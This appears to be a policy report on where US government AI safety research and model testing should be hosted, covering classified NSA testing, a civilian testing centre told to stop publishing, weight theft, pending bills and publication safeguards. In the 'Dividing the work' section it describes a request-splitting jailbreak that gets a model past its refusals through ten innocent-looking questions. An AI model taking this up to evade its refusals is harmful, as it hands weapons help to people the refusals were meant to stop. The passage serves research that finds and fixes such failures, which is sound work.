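Government testing outside the laboratories shows how much civilian control protects the freedom to publish. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after new models proved able to carry out serious cyberattacks. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models.

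The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. Officials can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, and the order does not name the Energy Department or its laboratories.

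There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A public list of the attacks a model can perform would be useful to criminals, and developers could train their models to do well on a public test. But secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. The tests of Claude had a milder version of this weakness, since the NNSA both supplied the warning signs and checked the results.

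The Commerce Department already had a civilian testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tested models before their release and published reports on what they could do and how they compared.

That changed within days of the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in the Hindustan Times, reported that officials including the National Cyber Director had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. The centre went on testing models internally. The order contains no such instruction, so an informal request seems to have been enough. The article relies on unnamed sources for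 this, but it is easier to confirm that the centre then stopped publishing.

In November the centre was still not publishing. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared this would let politicians soften or suppress findings. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

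The Commerce Department's centre was thus free to publish because it was civilian, but only for as long as its superiors allowed. The NSA's tests were classified from the start. The Office of Science is also a civilian part of the executive branch, and its laboratories could receive a similar request. CAISER's staff would be in the most comparable position, because they test AI for government agencies that may control the results.

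A university team using Frontier would be in a stronger position than CAISSI, because it could publish through the university and keep its own copies of its work. Officials could threaten the university's grants, but they could not stop the paper just by calling the laboratory. Geiping and colleagues had this protection because of who employed most of them and where they kept their files.

Weapons laboratories are not always the more secretive of the two, either. Los Alamos published its biology study in December 2025, and six months later officials told the civilian centre to stop. But the study came out before that order and was less politically important than a report on the cyber abilities of a leading company's newest model. A similar paper might have been harder to publish in the second half of 2026.

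### Whether the sponsor or the laboratory decides the topic

The table sets out the cases by what might have influenced their subjects.

| Work | Host | Support | Subject | Available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude | NNSA and unnamed laboratories | NNSA and Anthropic | Nuclear weapons | Outline and accuracy figures |
| Biology study | Los Alamos | LDRD, with models from OpenAI | Biological misuse | Full paper |
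| Mjölnir | Livermore | Energy Department's cybersecurity office | Attacks on AI in the energy sector | The platform, for the energy sector |
| CAISER | Oak Ridge | Several agencies, including military ones | Attacks on AI | Descriptions of the tools |
| Huginn | Oak Ridge's machine | INCITE, universities, agencies, companies and foundations | How models reason | Paper, data, code and model |

Four of the five cases concern weapons or attacks, and one of those four is at Oak Ridge. Both kinds of laboratory therefore lean towards security. The lean is stronger at the weapons laboratories, which have the only two cases about nuclear or biological weapons. Both lists omit classified work and smaller open projects that attracted no press attention.

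Livermore's testbed and CAISER are the most useful pair to compare because their subjects are so similar, though their hosts are different kinds of laboratory. Both work for agencies that want to protect computer systems from attack, and that purpose explains the similarity much better than who oversees each laboratory.

A sponsor's purpose explains more about how open the research is than the type of sponsor does. The Office of Naval Research and DARPA, which is also one of CAISER's partners, helped fund Huginn, along with the National Science Foundation, Amazon, Capital One and Open Philanthropy, a foundation known for funding AI safety research. Despite the military funding, the project did not become a study of weapons, and the team released its model. Grants for basic research at universities usually leave scientists free to publish, whereas an agency that asks a laboratory to find weaknesses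 in the agency's systems wants the results for its own use.

The biology study is harder to explain by sponsorship, because LDRD paid for it and no outside agency had to order it. Los Alamos chose it, probably because it had biologists and a security mission, and OpenAI needed the test for its own safety framework. The 2023 executive order on AI had also called for the national laboratories to help evaluate leading models. The kind of laboratory seems to have mattered here, and a director at Berkeley with the same money might well have chosen a different project.

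The kind of laboratory matters even more when testing AI on nuclear topics, because an ordinary Office of Science group could not mark the answers. The Genesis Mission may strengthen this division of labour. According to Scientific American, seven of the 26 challenges the department set for it concern nuclear weapons and national security, and the weapons laboratories are the natural place for that work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes its partnerships with companies and universities as a way to conduct national security research, create safeguards and train people in AI.

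None of these cases, at either kind of laboratory, is a close precedent for a team studying deception in AI models. Such a team could apply for LDRD money at Los Alamos or Livermore, but it would need to link its work to defence. It could join CAISER at Oak Ridge if it could present deception as a security weakness. If it applied for time on Frontier from a university, it could keep its original question and still invite a colleague from Livermore, as the Huginn team did.

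## Arguments and proposals on where safety research should be placed

The Huginn researchers stayed with their own employers and borrowed a computer, so they did not need a permanent host. A ten-year safety programme would need staff, a budget and somewhere to keep sensitive models, so its choice of host would matter more. It could be based at a weapons laboratory or an Office of Science laboratory, divide its work between the two, or stay outside both.

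### The case for the weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratories have the clearest case for hosting tests of AI models' nuclear weapons knowledge, because their staff know the secret answers. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has made a similar argument for government testing in general. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he said outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

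This is a good reason to give weapons tests to cleared staff, but it hardly applies to the rest of safety research. Nobody needs a clearance to study what makes an open-weight model refuse a request. Even people who want cleared testers may prefer another agency. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have the NSA review powerful models before release. The reviews would cover serious cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

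A second argument concerns the theft of model weights. Some safety research needs the weights of a closed model, which a rival government would want. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin calls it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights from American AI companies. If so, China may have fuller access to the best American models than the US government does. A weapons laboratory could help protect weights because it has armed guards, cleared staff and networks with no connection to the internet.

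However, a laboratory's copy of a model is usually an extra one, because the developer keeps its own. Suppose thieves have a 10 percent chance of stealing the developer's copy in a given year and a 1 percent chance of stealing the laboratory's, and the two risks are independent. The chance that they get the model from somewhere is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 10.9 percent.

If the second copy were at a host no more secure than the developer, the chance would be:

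1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 19 percent.

Strong security at the laboratory keeps the added risk small, but it does not protect the developer's copy. It also matters much less for open-weight models.

Stable funding is the weakest of the three arguments for placing safety research at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The weapons budget is growing, and the law guarantees these laboratories some funding for Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). But a safety team would benefit only while its work seemed useful to the laboratory's defence mission.

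### Security risks of company partnerships

Bringing AI companies into a nuclear weapons laboratory creates security risks. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that much AI work happens outside the classified networks. Researchers often prepare data, train models and share files on less restricted systems. A hacker who breaks into one of these systems to steal a company's model might also find information related to nuclear weapons.

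If a foreign intruder seemed to be exploring systems connected to nuclear weapons, US officials might also misread ordinary commercial espionage as preparation for an attack and retaliate more strongly than they otherwise would. Wentz sees a possible benefit, since the danger of a harsh response may deter some thieves. But relying on deterrence would be unwise, because a government that steals weights through hired hackers may not know exactly whose network they have entered.

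Better security at a laboratory may lead thieves to target the universities and companies that share data with it, which could be easier to break into. The American Science Cloud would add many such partners. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has used stolen API keys (codes that let one program use another) and hijacked cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.

CSIS recommends checking the identity of everyone who joins the science cloud and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. Wentz also wants Congress to renew a 2015 law that helps companies and agencies share information about cyberattacks, and to extend the federal protections for critical infrastructure to leading AI companies. He reasons from how hackers usually behave and does not cite a break-in at any laboratory's AI partnership, so the size of the risk is hard to judge. His analysis still gives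 good reason to keep a company's closed weights away from projects that do not need them. An interpretability team using open-weight models would attract fewer thieves and could share its work with far less worry.

### The case for the Office of Science laboratories

Office of Science laboratories already follow many of the practices that open safety research requires, so a team would not need an exception to work openly. Outside scientists rank the proposals for INCITE, researchers from most countries can apply to join a project, and users of Frontier agree to try to publish.

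Easy access for outsiders is particularly valuable in AI safety. Semafor's *View*, a column on the government's secret testing framework, says that private companies know much more about AI safety than the government does. If that is right, a host needs company researchers and independent critics to come and go, which they can do more easily at Argonne than at a weapons laboratory.

Oak Ridge's work with health records partly answers a possible objection that an open laboratory cannot protect anything sensitive. The Department of Energy's *DOE Advancing Safe and Secure AI Research Infrastructure* (2024) describes CITADEL, a system that Oak Ridge developed with the Department of Veterans Affairs so that researchers could analyse veterans' health records on a supercomputer while protecting patients' privacy. A similar arrangement might suit an evaluation that uses confidential but unclassified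 data, though it would be a less convincing way to guard the newest closed model against a foreign intelligence service.

Political control is a more serious objection. Peer review affects which projects win computing time, but officials decide how much time is available. Suppose reviewers rank a safety project tenth and the machine has room for 12 projects of that size. If officials set aside a third of the time for the Genesis Mission, only eight projects will fit. The safety project would lose its place even though every reviewer treated it fairly. An order from Washington could have the same effect at a weapons laboratory, but the team there would probably have had fewer outside reviewers supporting it.

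### Dividing the work

A safety programme could do its open research at an Office of Science laboratory and its secret tests at a weapons laboratory. The difficult part is deciding which findings can move between them.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wants officials to publish thresholds for AI models and keep the detailed tests secret. She cites export controls as one precedent, explaining that the government has for decades published technical limits, such as the key lengths of encryption products, while keeping its methods of assessing those products classified. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them without learning how the government tested their products.

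A safety programme could share its general findings while withholding the dangerous details. For example, a cleared team at Livermore might find that a model gives useful weapons advice when someone breaks a request into ten innocent-looking questions. The team could not publish the questions or the answers, but it could announce that the model crossed a published threshold and tell colleagues at Argonne that splitting up a request defeats the model's refusals.

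The Argonne team would then try to reproduce the failure on a harmless subject, using an open-weight model. For example, it could train the model to keep a made-up recipe secret and test whether ten small questions get the model to reveal it. If they do, the team can study what happens inside the model and publish an explanation and a possible fix. The Livermore team would test the fix on the original questions. The NNSA did part of this when it gave Anthropic its list of warning signs.

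Findings would sometimes have to move in the other direction. If the open team unexpectedly found something dangerous, it would stop sharing that result, give it to a named reviewer and receive an answer by a fixed date. It could still publish everything else.

This arrangement could slowly become more secretive, because reviewers may lose their jobs for releasing something dangerous but will probably face no consequences for withholding a harmless finding. The agencies that controlled wartime patents tended to leave secrecy orders in place for much the same reason.

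The White House's testing scheme shows how little the public may learn without a firm rule on publication. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that officials had finished the framework under Executive Order 14409 but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even confirm that a company took part. Semafor defends some of this secrecy because early access to a model could help the government with cyber defence and attack. That would justify hiding the methods of attack, but it is a weaker reason for hiding the standard that a model has to meet.

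### Universities, civilian agencies and independent institutes

Safety researchers could also work outside both kinds of laboratory. A university would usually give them the most freedom to choose questions and publish, but it might not have enough computing power for the larger training experiments. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme led by the National Science Foundation, tried to fill that gap by pooling computers, data and models from agencies and companies. The Department of Energy contributed an Argonne testbed of specialised AI chips and kept Summit, an older Oak Ridge supercomputer, running until October 2024 instead of retiring it at the end of 2023.

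A science agency led the pilot, while the laboratories ran some of the machines. This arrangement could shield researchers from some of the Energy Department's priorities. But Summit's extension lasted only ten months, less time than many training studies need, and university researchers still depended on a laboratory's hardware. A university without its own large machine may therefore still need an Office of Science laboratory to host its work.

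A civilian agency could offer permanent staff and some public accountability. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for AI regulation in October 2026 that include a federal role in testing. *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that NIST would write the standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers would need an independent audit before releasing covered models.

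CAISI, the testing centre that NIST already houses, is a discouraging example. It halted publishing, and the Associated Press reports that its director was fired within days of being hired in April 2026 and that his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST is now also its acting director. A permanent agency with its own statute might do better. In 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models to reduce biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Senator Reed's office). They considered a new agency for the job, but such an agency would take years to hire experts and acquire computers.

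An independent institute would be free of that chain of command but would still need companies to give it access to their models. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom suggests California consider having state officials assign evaluations to licensed auditors, so that companies no longer choose who examines them.

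The same panel wants the state to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The service could eventually give safety researchers an alternative to federal machines. But a 10 percent surcharge on $100 million of fees would raise only $10 million, a small fraction of the price of a supercomputer like Frontier. As of November 2026, these were still recommendations to the state legislature.

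### The Department of Energy AI Act

The *Department of Energy AI Act*, which U.S. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced in July 2024, is the most detailed plan for hosting safety research at the laboratories. Section 3 named alignment more directly than most bills have, defining it as safety research that aims to "make AI systems behave in line with human intentions".

Section 4 of the bill would have given the Energy Secretary 180 days to set up a central AI programme. Within three years, the programme would have had to start research across the department on AI risks, reliability, safety, trustworthiness and alignment. It would also have had to create classified and unclassified data platforms. This requirement implies some division between open and secret work, but the bill did not assign either to one kind of laboratory.

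The Secretary of Energy would have chosen national laboratories to run at least eight AI research centres, through a merit-reviewed competition open to all seventeen laboratories. Each centre would have brought in researchers from universities and companies, but its director would have had to be a laboratory employee. Each would have received at least $30 million a year for five to seven years, with a possible renewal for five more. An alignment group in one of these centres could have planned well beyond the usual three years of an LDRD project.

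Under the bill, a separate programme would have assessed seven dangers of AI, including help with nuclear weapons, deception of human operators, and independent action that conflicts with human intentions. The Secretary would have had to consult the heads of Homeland Security, Defense, Commerce, national intelligence and the NSA. Most of these officials work on security, and the list did not include the National Science Foundation, so the programme might have treated deception mainly as a threat to government systems.

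The bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, though Congress would have had to provide the money through annual spending bills. At least $240 million a year, a tenth of the total, was meant for the eight centres. The bill would not have given researchers a right to publish, reserved machine time or a limit on how long release review could take. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

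### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a programme in the Energy Department to test advanced models. Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reports that testers would examine a model's weights and training data, try to make it misbehave, and arrange evaluations by third parties. Developers would receive the results, and the Energy Secretary would use them to design a permanent system for evaluating AI.

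The Secretary oversees both kinds of laboratory and could involve either. The weapons laboratories would be the obvious hosts for work on nuclear questions, while outside evaluators might find it easier to work at Oak Ridge or Argonne. Access to weights and training data would let testers study how a closed model works inside, which few independent researchers can do. It would also give companies a strong reason to insist on confidentiality, so few outsiders might read the programme's evaluations, even if they were excellent.

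The bill would also create a conflict of interest for the department, which would be judging companies' models while accepting free computing from some of those companies through the Genesis Mission. A laboratory could reduce the conflict by keeping its evaluators separate from the staff who manage partnerships, but both groups would still answer to the same Secretary.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the White House opposes heavy regulation because it could slow American companies in their competition with China. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

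The new Congress may be more sympathetic. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the elections left Democrats with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. With every Democrat in favour, supporters would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a presidential veto. Wiblin thinks that ending a filibuster is probably achievable for an AI bill, but that overriding a veto would be very difficult. He also suggests attaching AI measures to legislation that Congress has to pass, which is how the ban on visitors to the weapons laboratories became law.

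### A common scale for AI hazards

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy outline from November, would have the laboratories help set hazard levels for AI models, working with NIST and with defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. Each level would have its own required safeguards. The outline compares the levels to the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the government's biosafety levels for work with germs. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

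Such a scale would need both Office of Science and nuclear weapons laboratories. Staff with security clearances would have to judge which answers about nuclear weapons belong at the highest level. Setting a level for loss of control would depend more on research into deception and autonomy, much of which scientists can do in the open. Publishing the scale would also give both groups a common way to report results, much as De Mooy proposes.

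The timetable is optimistic. Agencies would have six months to test the levels against real incidents and publish them with an implementation plan. The Los Alamos biology study took almost three times as long and was still inconclusive. The first levels would therefore have to be based mostly on existing research, and officials would need to revise them often.

Federal examiners would also work inside AI companies while models are being built, with full access to the models and facilities. This would reduce the need to move closed weights to a laboratory for testing, and so avoid some of the theft risk. It would do little for open safety research unless the examiners could publish. The outline is not a bill, and it would not reserve money, staff or machines at any laboratory.

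### Safeguards a host could adopt

A laboratory could make itself a better host without waiting for Congress by putting several protections in a user agreement or research contract before a project begins.

| Safeguard | Threat it meets | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Written right to publish | A manager or sponsor suppresses an unwelcome result | Classification officials; Congress, through secrecy and export laws |
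| Reserved machine time | A newer priority displaces the project | The NNSA or Office of Science; the Energy Secretary; Congress, by cutting the budget |
| Outside peer review | Officials favour projects that suit their own programmes | The managers who make the final choice |
| Time limit on release review | Delay makes the findings obsolete | Classification officials, who can refuse release or require more time |
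| Notice before a machine changes networks | The team loses the machine during an experiment | The NNSA or the Energy Secretary, especially in an emergency |

A right to publish is most useful when a university holds it. It should explicitly cover negative and embarrassing results, which a sponsor is most likely to dispute, and require reviewers to give a written legal reason for each passage they remove. Officials could still classify a finding, but they could no longer suppress a paper with an informal request to the laboratory.

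The laboratory should reserve enough computing time to check the work as well as do it. If a training run needs 60,000 node-hours, the laboratory might reserve another 20,000 so that an outside group can reproduce one of the smaller models. The contract could promise equivalent time on another machine if officials need the first one. An Office of Science laboratory could keep that promise fairly easily, because Frontier and Aurora are both open. Los Alamos would have more trouble finding a substitute for its main open AI machine.

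Peer review will help only if the panel includes people who understand AI safety. A panel of fusion and climate scientists might reasonably prefer projects with clearer scientific results. The laboratory could publish the panel's rankings, so that a manager who passed over a highly rated safety project would have to explain why.

Gottheimer's bill includes a time limit that laboratories could usefully adapt for reviewing papers. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer could generally go ahead if the government missed the deadline. A laboratory could not safely release a paper just because a reviewer was late, since the paper might contain nuclear secrets, but it could send the overdue paper straight to the laboratory director, who would have to give a decision and a reason within a week. Authors would then wait at most 67 days, unless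 someone found material that the law required them to withhold.

How much notice a team needs before a network change depends on the experiment. A team that trains four models one after another, at 20 days each, and then needs 30 days to copy and check its files would need at least 110 days to finish safely. Six months' notice would leave room for a failed run. A promise of that much notice would have helped Venado's users, though the NNSA could still break it if a weapons problem were urgent enough.

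A laboratory director who signs these promises cannot bind the NNSA Administrator or the Energy Secretary, so a team should also ask the department's site office to approve the terms. No contract can allow a team to include a collaborator whom the law excludes.
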